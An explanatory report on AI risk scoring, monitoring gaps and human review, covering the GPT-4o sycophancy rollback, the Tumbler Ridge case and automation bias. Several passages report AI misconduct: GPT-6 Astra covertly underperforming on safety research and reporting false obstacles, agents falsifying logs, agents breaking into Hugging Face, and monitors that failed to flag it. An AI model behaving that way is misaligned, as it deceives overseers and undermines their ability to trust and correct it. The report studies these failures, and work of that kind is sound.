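Ideally, an organisation would choose weights by checking which signals had predicted harm in the past. It would need records of many similar systems, with the same signals recorded for each and a reliable account of any harm that followed. Hardly any organisations have such records, so most weights come from judgement or convenience.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of robots and other AI agents that act in the physical world, calculates its overall score using 22 adjustable weights. None of them is calibrated on evidence, and all are equal by default. Equal weights are still a judgment that every item matters equally, and splitting one item into two would double its influence. The benchmark reports each part of the score separately and recommends that future studies rank the systems under at least three sets of weights and point out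 any whose rank changes.

This check takes almost no effort. If one system comes out riskiest under every plausible set of weights, the choice of weights hardly matters. If the order keeps changing, as it does for A and B, the evidence doesn't support a ranking.

Outsiders can't check a risk score when the supplier keeps its calculation secret. Commercial platforms advertise AI governance features such as inventories of a system's components, but Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* that the contents are hard to examine. A customer who buys a risk score should ask for the inputs, the weights and the treatment of missing data. Without these details, the customer can't tell whether the score reflects a danger, a gap in monitoring or the supplier's preferences.

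### What a score is good for

Despite these problems, a combined score can help people decide what to look at first. A team with 200 AI systems and time to review only 20 needs some way to choose. A written formula treats similar systems alike, regardless of who is on duty or how persuasive a system's owner is. It also records the team's priorities, so that others can challenge them. Muhammad and colleagues present their baseline scores partly as a triage tool, for use before a closer assessment.

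A rough score is good enough for deciding which systems to review first. If the riskiest system comes third in the queue instead of first, the team will still review it. Consistent scores don't prove that the formula works, because a bad formula makes the same mistake every time. The team can test the formula by reviewing a few random systems from the bottom of the list. If these are as dangerous as the ones at the top, the formula isn't working.

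A score that triggers an immediate action needs to be much more accurate. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that supervises AI agents while they work. One component looks for unusual behaviour, another checks compliance with rules, and a "shadow" agent tests the supervised agents' plans for dangerous steps. The platform is designed to score the behaviour and compliance signals with AIVSS, an AI vulnerability rating system from OWASP, a software security non-profit. AIVSS builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 and helps security teams decide what to fix first.

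AAGATE uses more than a severity score to decide how to act. A supervising agent feeds the measurements into a decision tree, a series of questions whose answers lead to an action such as tracking the problem, alerting somebody or quarantining an agent. In the most urgent cases, it can cut an agent off within milliseconds. A decision tree has an advantage over a weighted average because one severe finding can be enough to determine the action. But it still relies on the signals being right, and a false alarm could stop useful work before anyone had looked at it.

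### Profiles instead of a single number

Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory argue that a single global risk score is misleading because the same model can be used in very different ways. Their framework, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), examines a language model's files for signs of tampering, hidden code and other threats. It records the results in 41 fields and keeps the evidence for them.

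Some of these results make little sense in an average. In one trial, the researchers changed a single byte in a model file, and the scanner rejected the file because its digital fingerprint no longer matched. In another, the scanner refused to load a file in a format that can contain malicious code. Somebody has to deal with these faults, however well the model does on other tests. The results of the framework's test for contaminated data are much less certain. In a small trial with 30 items, the test had an AUROC of 0.65 on contaminated data, compared with 0.51, about chance, for a control. Nathanson and colleagues treat its results as a reason to look further, not as grounds for accepting or rejecting a model.

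One proposal is to use profiles, which are sets of weights designed for a particular task and setting. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers might care most about tampering, while a company that offers a public chatbot might care most about jailbreaks. Each profile would list its weights and show how changing them affects the result, so people could see why the ranking of two models depends on the use.

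The argument is convincing, but Nathanson and colleagues leave designing and calibrating the profiles to future work. A profile that produces one number per use still needs weights, and profiles don't improve the evidence for those weights. They do make it harder to apply a number to a use it wasn't intended for.

Emmerson and colleagues designed their index to make its assumptions visible, then asked 21 people to explore it and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small, the researchers recruited whoever was available, and the questionnaire measured only what people believed they understood. Still, a bare number in a board report, with no assumptions shown, would probably leave even more room for misunderstanding.

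### Inferring hidden risks

CENTRY, the proposal by Banerjee and Raju for inferring hidden risks from a system's behaviour, takes a different approach to combining evidence. The software keeps an estimate, with its uncertainty, of the risk from each of three sources: the data, the hardware and the model. It updates these estimates after every interaction, in a cycle of four steps:

1. Predict: the software forecasts how the AI system and its surroundings will behave next.
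2. Surprise: it compares the forecast with what happens. An event to which it gave a probability *p* has a surprise of −ln p, so less likely events are more surprising.
3. Explain: it revises its estimates of the hidden risks to account for what happened.
4. Learn: it adjusts its own forecasting model and its rules for intervening.

The third step approximates Bayesian updating, which multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by how well that explanation predicted the evidence. Suppose the software thinks there is a 60% chance that a fault lies in the data and a 40% chance that it lies in the model. It then sees an odd answer, which would occur 10% of the time if the data were at fault and 5% of the time if the model were. The new probability that the data are at fault is:

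(0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 75%

If each fault would produce the odd answer 5% of the time, seeing that answer leaves the probability at 60%. A thousand more such answers would not change it, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour. The conclusion would then rest entirely on the initial guess. Banerjee and Raju accept this limit, saying that their division of risk into three sources is a working convention and that behaviour alone may not identify each source's effect. An engineer could distinguish the two explanations by replacing the data, leaving the model as it is and checking whether the behaviour changes.

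Banerjee and Raju illustrate the cycle with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. A clinician asks about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies confidently, without a source, that no special monitoring is needed. CENTRY had given such an answer a probability of 4%, so the answer's surprise is 3.2, above the alert threshold of 2.5. The software then puts the risk rating for the data at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, and the ratings for the hardware and the model below 0.04. It switches off an unreliable document source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. Its forecast for the data rating falls to 0.02.

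Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for the illustration. The example shows how the calculations fit together, but not that software could work out from a single reply that the data were to blame. It also shows that a risk rating may reveal little about behaviour. After the intervention, the data's risk rating drops from 0.977 to 0.02, but the predicted chance of another overconfident answer falls only from 4% to 3.9%.

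The paper also contains 28 theorems, each with its own conditions. One guarantees that all three risks will stay within their limits for a set number of steps, with a chance of failure of at most δ. It applies only if the organisation knows how far off its estimated probabilities of breaking a limit could be and has interventions that keep those probabilities low enough. Over ten steps there are 30 ways to fail, one for each risk at each step, so a 95% guarantee that splits the remaining 5% evenly allows each a probability of only about 0.17%. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 1,800 independent trials without a failure, and nobody can observe the hidden risks directly.

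Some of the long-term guarantees assume that any excess risk shrinks, on average, from each step to the next, which comes close to assuming that the regulation works. Banerjee and Raju say that an organisation would have to establish such conditions for its own system, and that they have not yet tested CENTRY in experiments. So far, CENTRY describes precisely what a continuous risk estimate would require, but there is no evidence that its estimates are accurate.

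### When the score becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the idea, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any measure that people have a reason to improve. A risk score may track danger reasonably well until a team is rewarded for lowering it. The team will then look for the easiest way to lower the score, which may not be to make the system safer.

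System B scores 4.0 with the first set of weights. If its team switched off the monitor that raises usage flags, and the company counted the missing rating as zero, the score would fall to 2.75. The team could get part of that reduction by raising the threshold for a flag or making incidents harder to report. System A's team could train the system on questions like those in the test. If that lowered the test rating from 8 to 5, the score would fall from 5.0 to 3.5, even if the system behaved no better with real users.

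When a score has tiers, a small change in judgement can move a risk from one tier to another. Six of the 29 vulnerabilities in the CORTEX example score 0.705, just above the threshold for "High". If somebody decided that the chatbot's safeguards justified a residual risk of 0.55 instead of 0.60, all six would drop to 0.697 and become "Moderate". Both residual risk values are within the framework's normal range, so an auditor would find it hard to object to the change.

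In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had taken second place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released to the public. When the released version joined the ranking, it came 32nd. LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. The ranking measured popularity rather than risk, but the incentive is the same, because a high place is valuable and gives developers a reason to build models for the ranking. OpenAI had a related problem that month, when training that relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people.

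AI systems can also game the score themselves, as agents in the Hugging Face incident did when they falsified parts of their logs. Training a model to get a good risk score gives it an incentive to do the same.

Several precautions make a score harder to manipulate. Emmerson and colleagues leave the original wording of public test questions out of their index, because models may have memorised it during training. *Recursive Governance* lets the business unit that owns an agent propose its impact rating, but requires the chief risk officer or a delegate to sign it too. An organisation can also keep some tests secret, treat missing data as a reason for review, and have people outside the team check random cases. If the score improves while these checks find as many problems as before, the team has probably learned to improve the score without reducing the risk.

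## Which risks do automated signals miss?

The version of GPT-4o that flattered people had passed almost every check OpenAI ran on it. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. The model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check that came before the release:

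| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious people, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
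| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. But none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to good test results than to a few testers' unease and released the model. It later said this was the wrong decision.

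Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful on its own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so behavior the model had learned from those ratings was likely to score well.

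In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks OpenAI's product more likely became too flattering through an error in training and evaluation than by design, as some respected people in AI suspected. If OpenAI had wanted a more flattering product, its signals would not have missed anything. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and argues that with so many it is easy to assume they cover everything. Participants in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues raised a similar worry about the "streetlight effect", searching where data is plentiful instead of where the problem probably is.

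### Did OpenAI's changes hold?

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said bad behaviour could now block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. Volunteers would try some models before launch, and every update would come with an explanation of its known limitations.

There is little public evidence on whether these promises have been kept. In April 2025, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance played no part in its release decisions. By October, the company was publishing figures on emotional attachment to ChatGPT from both automated tests and live use, which is an improvement. The promise to stop a launch because testers feel uneasy is much harder to check, since outsiders rarely learn that a launch was stopped.

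The more recent GPT-6.2 Astra had excellent benchmark scores but mostly negative user feedback, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models nice to work with. Releasing the model anyway doesn't break OpenAI's promise, because an irritating assistant isn't necessarily harmful, and one commentator's impression of the feedback isn't a representative survey.

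### Harms that are undefined or out of sight

A monitor can easily miss a harm that its instructions don't describe. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been doing poor work on safety research. The model added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the company as saying that its researchers noticed the behaviour first and that its monitors had not flagged it as misalignment. In most sessions, the model's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform.

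Once people had noticed the pattern, OpenAI measured it by giving Astra matched coding tasks and changing only the stated purpose. Astra met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria when the work was described as advancing AI capabilities, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The cause is still unclear. Marcus Williams, quoted by Mowshowitz, says there is no evidence of a strategy, and that the model may treat such tasks as suspicious without being inclined to refuse them.

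Other harms happen where the provider has no logs. In the scam with AI-generated pictures of missing dogs, the maker of the image software could have seen a request for a picture of a dog, but the fraud took place elsewhere. Employers can also lack records of how their own staff use AI. Participants told Rao and colleagues that employees who have an approved AI tool may still ask a chatbot some questions through a personal account. The employer's dashboard would then cover only the approved tool, and would probably leave out the questions that staff preferred to keep private.

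### Harms that are slow or thinly spread

An A/B test that lasts a few weeks can't detect a harm that takes months to develop, such as loss of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to point out growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

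The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. But a monitor of the software's performance would have missed the fall entirely, because it would have covered only the examinations in which doctors used the software. Finding this harm required measuring how well doctors performed without AI. Rao and colleagues list the effort of tracking results over long periods as a barrier to monitoring, and few organisations are likely to make that effort for a problem they don't yet suspect.

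Harm can also be spread too thinly to see in any individual. Suppose an update to a chatbot raises the share of users who make a rash decision each month from 10% to 10.1%. If the chatbot had 500 million users, as ChatGPT did each week in April 2025, 500,000 more people would make a rash decision that month. None of them could tell that the update was responsible, since most people who made a rash decision would have done so anyway. An A/B test would need about 1.4 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would have to record rash decisions.

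A medical case shows how long such a harm can go unnoticed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that selected patients in the United States for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted medical costs as a measure of need. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

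The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. An individual patient couldn't have detected it either, because a single score doesn't show that someone equally sick got a higher one. Researchers found the harm only when they compared thousands of patients' scores with their actual health.

### Harms that depend on context or on other systems

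The same words can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examines MSSBench, a benchmark that pairs each request with two pictures, one of a safe scene and one of an unsafe one. A request for tips on practising a golf swing, for instance, needs a warning if the picture shows a crowded room but not if it shows an empty field. Two small models answered a sample of these requests, and a human annotator marked each answer in which the model refused, warned of danger or told the user to be careful.

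| Model | Flagged answers, unsafe scenes | Flagged answers, safe scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 5 of 22 | 6 of 22 |

Qwen was almost as likely to warn people who were in no danger as people who were, so there is little sign that it understood the pictures. A test that used only the unsafe scenes would have made it look fairly careful, because 75% of its answers there included a warning or refusal. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference between the two settings, and larger models may do better. Testing each request in both settings is a safeguard that any benchmark of this kind could add with little extra work.

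Two systems can each work as intended and still cause trouble together. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described how two booksellers on Amazon came to ask millions of dollars for a textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each full round of updates therefore multiplied both prices by:

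0.9983 × 1.27 ≈ 1.27

At that rate, the price grows more than tenfold in ten rounds. It peaked at $23.7 million. Either rule would have been harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, so testing each program separately would not have revealed the problem.

AI agents have more ways to affect one another, as OpenAI discovered when hundreds of supposedly separate agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Changes within a single system can also interact. OpenAI had tested many of the adjustments in its GPT-4o update individually. An update with ten changes has 45 pairs and more than 1,000 combinations of two or more, so a developer can't test them all. The developer can test the final combination thoroughly, but still has to know what to look for.

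### Questions that measurement can't settle

Better measurement could close many of these gaps. OpenAI could write a test for sycophancy, and a hospital can regularly check how well its doctors perform without AI. But some disagreements would remain even with perfect measurements. One way to recognise them is to ask whether two people who accept the same facts could still reach different decisions.

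Lambert raises the possibility that the flattering version of GPT-4o may have been a better assistant in most conversations and a bad one only for personal reflection and debate. Even if OpenAI had known this for certain, and exactly how many people would benefit or come to harm, it would still have had to decide how much convenience for the majority could justify encouraging a smaller number of people in their worst ideas. An experiment can measure the benefits and harms, but it can't determine how to weigh them against each other.

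Calculating expected harm, by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results, doesn't remove this problem. Suppose one system causes a loss of 1 to each of a million people, and another seriously injures 100 people, with each injury counted as a loss of 10,000. Both losses total a million, so the formula treats the systems as equally risky. Many people would consider the second system worse because a few individuals are harmed so badly, while others would say that only the total matters. The result also depends on someone's decision to count a serious injury as 10,000 rather than 100,000.

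Who bears a risk matters as well as its size. People who use a chatbot have at least chosen to use it, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the tests that led to the break-in and gained nothing from the results. Measuring the damage more precisely wouldn't show whether OpenAI was entitled to impose that risk on another organisation.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring broader, democratic feedback into ChatGPT's default behaviour. A survey could measure what users want, but someone would still have to decide whether people who don't use ChatGPT should have a say, and whether a majority may accept a risk that falls mainly on a vulnerable minority.

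When an organisation sets a threshold for reviewing a system, it decides how much undetected harm to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions. This can easily pass for a technical decision because engineers can calculate how often each possible threshold would have raised an alarm, but they have no special authority to make that choice on behalf of the people affected.

### Can AI judges supply the missing judgement?

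One reply is that AI models will soon be able to notice what the tests leave out and judge how much it matters. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related ability, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The quality of a proposal, like the testers' unease about GPT-4o, is hard to reduce to a metric.

The researchers, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, had a Claude model write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four safety researchers from a group of ten scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test used only the 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

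| Who judged | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Experts before discussion, at any level of confidence | 53% |
| Experts after discussion, where the labeller was strongly confident | 68% |
| Experts on the final 92 pairs (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 at maximum effort, on the final pairs | 60% |
| Weakest model, on the final pairs | about 41% |

Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, but even its 60% could be partly luck. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score 60% or more about 3% of the time, so if all 19 models guessed independently, there would be a 40–50% chance that at least one scored that high. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which suggests some real ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

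Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although their instructions told them not to. Fable 5's choices matched the experts' on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which, given its overall score, implies that they matched on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the experts.

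The experts' 77% also calls for caution, since it applies to pairs chosen because the answer seemed clear. Before the discussions, their agreement was little better than chance. A reader who commented on *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The experts and Fable 5 might both do better with more time. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which produce better research, so the test measures agreement with the experts rather than whether the experts are right.

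Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on a wider range of professional work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

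The follow-up in November included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie for first place on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. When people graded the work, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The automated index did not show this difference of about 17 points.

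Epoch also found that the models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which matters when AI is used as a judge. A provider that asked a model to review that model's own behaviour could run into the same bias. These weaknesses may not last. Anthropic's leading model gained about 17 points between the two rounds, which were only a few weeks apart, and two Claude models already matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

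Better AI judges would help most with gaps in measurement. A model that matched safety experts perfectly would have learned their priorities, but it wouldn't show whether the public shares them. A company that asks a model how much risk its customers should accept is still deciding whose values to apply when it chooses the model and instructions.

### Where automated audits have found more than people

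Automated audits have already found problems that people had overlooked, in more material than any team could have read. An AI agent searching old transcripts found three break-ins by Claude models. Clio, Anthropic's software for grouping conversations, exposed a network of accounts whose conversations looked innocent when read one at a time.

These searches had a fairly clear target, or at least a visible pattern to find. OpenAI's automated audit identified calculator hacking without being given that category, which is harder, but it did so only in a retrospective run.

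AI can also be good at reducing a harm once people know how to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced them and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Public benchmarks for these failures already existed, so the agents didn't have to discover that sycophancy was a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI's release process included no such benchmark, and its testers had only the impression that something was off.

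People and software also miss different things. The agent's first search left out the transcripts in which Anthropic's staff later came across the fourth break-in.

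## How well do people judge what the signals show?

Providers usually leave the most serious decisions about a flagged user to people. The quality of these decisions depends on what the reviewers can see, how many cases they must review and whether anyone acts on their conclusions. The best-documented example began in June 2025, when OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

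### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days that month, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. It judged that the messages did not show the "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" that its rule required at the time.

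Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI's software for recognising returning banned users didn't detect. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI found the second account only after the police had named her.

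The two sides disagree about what happened inside the company. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Several suits allege that leaders vetoed the recommendation and that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. Another executive calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

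### What the reviewers could have known

People who know the outcome tend to find the warning signs more obvious than they were. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told a second group that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. More than three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost, but a majority of the second group found the city negligent.

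In June 2025, the reviewers were judging several days of violent scenarios. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that these included a mass shooting at a shopping mall. Van Rootselaar later wrote, from her second account, that she had named a real mall as the target and herself as the attacker, and that the scenario hadn't been real. If her description is accurate, the messages were more specific than most violent fiction, and the employees who wanted to call the police had a reasonable case at the time. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that, according to the province's lawsuit, OpenAI had the user's name, email address and approximate location, so it could have told the police whom to look for.

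The reviewers couldn't have known that she would attack a school, or when. They also couldn't see her activity on the gaming platform Roblox, where she allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a mall. The police can combine reports from several companies with their own records, which is a reason for providers to refer a case before they are sure.

However, very few people who write about shootings carry one out. Suppose that one in 1,000 accounts like this one belongs to a future attacker. Managers who never called the police would be right about 999 of them and miss the attacker. A reviewer's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy is sensible, because it counts a needless police visit and a missed attack that kills eight people as equal errors.

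The attack came nearly eight months after the ban, so the danger in June was probably not "imminent" in the ordinary sense of the word, and OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly. The larger problem was the rule, which didn't cover serious dangers with no known date.

The strongest evidence came later, in Van Rootselaar's second account. According to Mother Jones, she used it to discuss firearms and explosives, and shortly before the attack she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings. OpenAI's lawyers reply that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that from November 2025 her use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three. Both claims may be true. No published evidence suggests that a reviewer saw any of these messages before the attack, so this part of the failure was in detection rather than judgement.

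More of the record may soon be public. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, including tactical advice about weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech. It also wants the cases moved to British Columbia, and the judge will hear that request on 17 December. The company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

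### Looser criteria and their cost

In a letter to Canadian ministers in late February 2026, OpenAI said it had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago", so that users no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time to be referred to the police. It did not answer Global News' question about exactly when the change took effect. The company said it would refer the June account if it found it today, and promised to reassess the thresholds of its detection software periodically. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

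OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many of these referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has more than 900 million weekly users, so it made about one referral for every 4.5 million of them. This very low rate doesn't show whether OpenAI referred the right cases.

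OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it links to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was conditionally released on 13 August. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The dates put his arrest around 20 June, so this referral can't be among the 200. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including referral outcomes.

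Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects the stricter reporting system to flag more innocent people. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he points out that software for detecting child sexual abuse material has flagged parents who photographed their children in the bath, and that people wrongly placed on no-fly lists have struggled to get off them.

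An invented example shows how an average can hide this drawback. Suppose that strict criteria lead to 50 referrals, 10 of which concern people who are planning an attack. Looser criteria lead to 200 referrals and find 16 such people. The share of correct referrals falls from 20% to 8%, but among the 150 *extra* referrals it is only 4%. Whether finding six more would-be attackers justifies referring 144 more innocent people depends partly on how the police respond, because a phone call harms an innocent person much less than an armed raid does.

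### The Raine lawsuit

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's software raised hundreds of flags and that nobody intervened. They sued the company on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

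Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025, and that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

OpenAI denies causing the death. In its November 2025 court response, the company said that Adam had misused ChatGPT and got around its safety measures, that he had thought about suicide long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

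No court has established these allegations as fact. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a judge coordinated the case with 12 others in early 2026. San Francisco's Superior Court will handle the pretrial work for all of them. The litigation was still at an early stage in August, when another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

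If the numbers are right, the pattern was visible before Adam's death. A single message with a score of 60% is weak evidence, but 20 flags in a week from one account is much stronger, and software can count flags by account. Outsiders would still need to know how many other accounts had as many flags. People could have reviewed 500 such accounts within days, but for half a million OpenAI would have needed a stricter rule or an automatic response.

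CADE explains in *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* that, under OpenAI's rules at the time, people reviewed conversations in which a user threatened somebody else, while a suicidal user got a sympathetic reply and a hotline number. Privacy may be a reason not to call the police about self-harm, but it doesn't rule out gentler steps. OpenAI has since introduced alerts to parents and trusted contacts.

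### Deferring to the machine

A person who reviews a flag may defer to the machine that raised it, even when the evidence they can see contradicts the flag. This tendency is called automation bias. The best experiments on it come from medicine, where researchers can compare people's decisions with a known answer.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to put breast scans into standard risk categories. The researchers showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

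| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half the cases when the suggestion was wrong. Some of those scans may have been hard to read anyway, but that would hardly explain a drop of 60 percentage points in the beginners' accuracy.

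Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with bad advice, these doctors did about 28 points worse on those cases.

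*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 7% of cases, they abandoned an initially correct answer after wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The experts did better overall with the AI system than without it, so removing the advice would have been a poor remedy.

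People can also give a machine's output too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that professional radiologists partly undervalued an AI system's predictions relative to their own. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image. But access to the patient's history improved their diagnoses.

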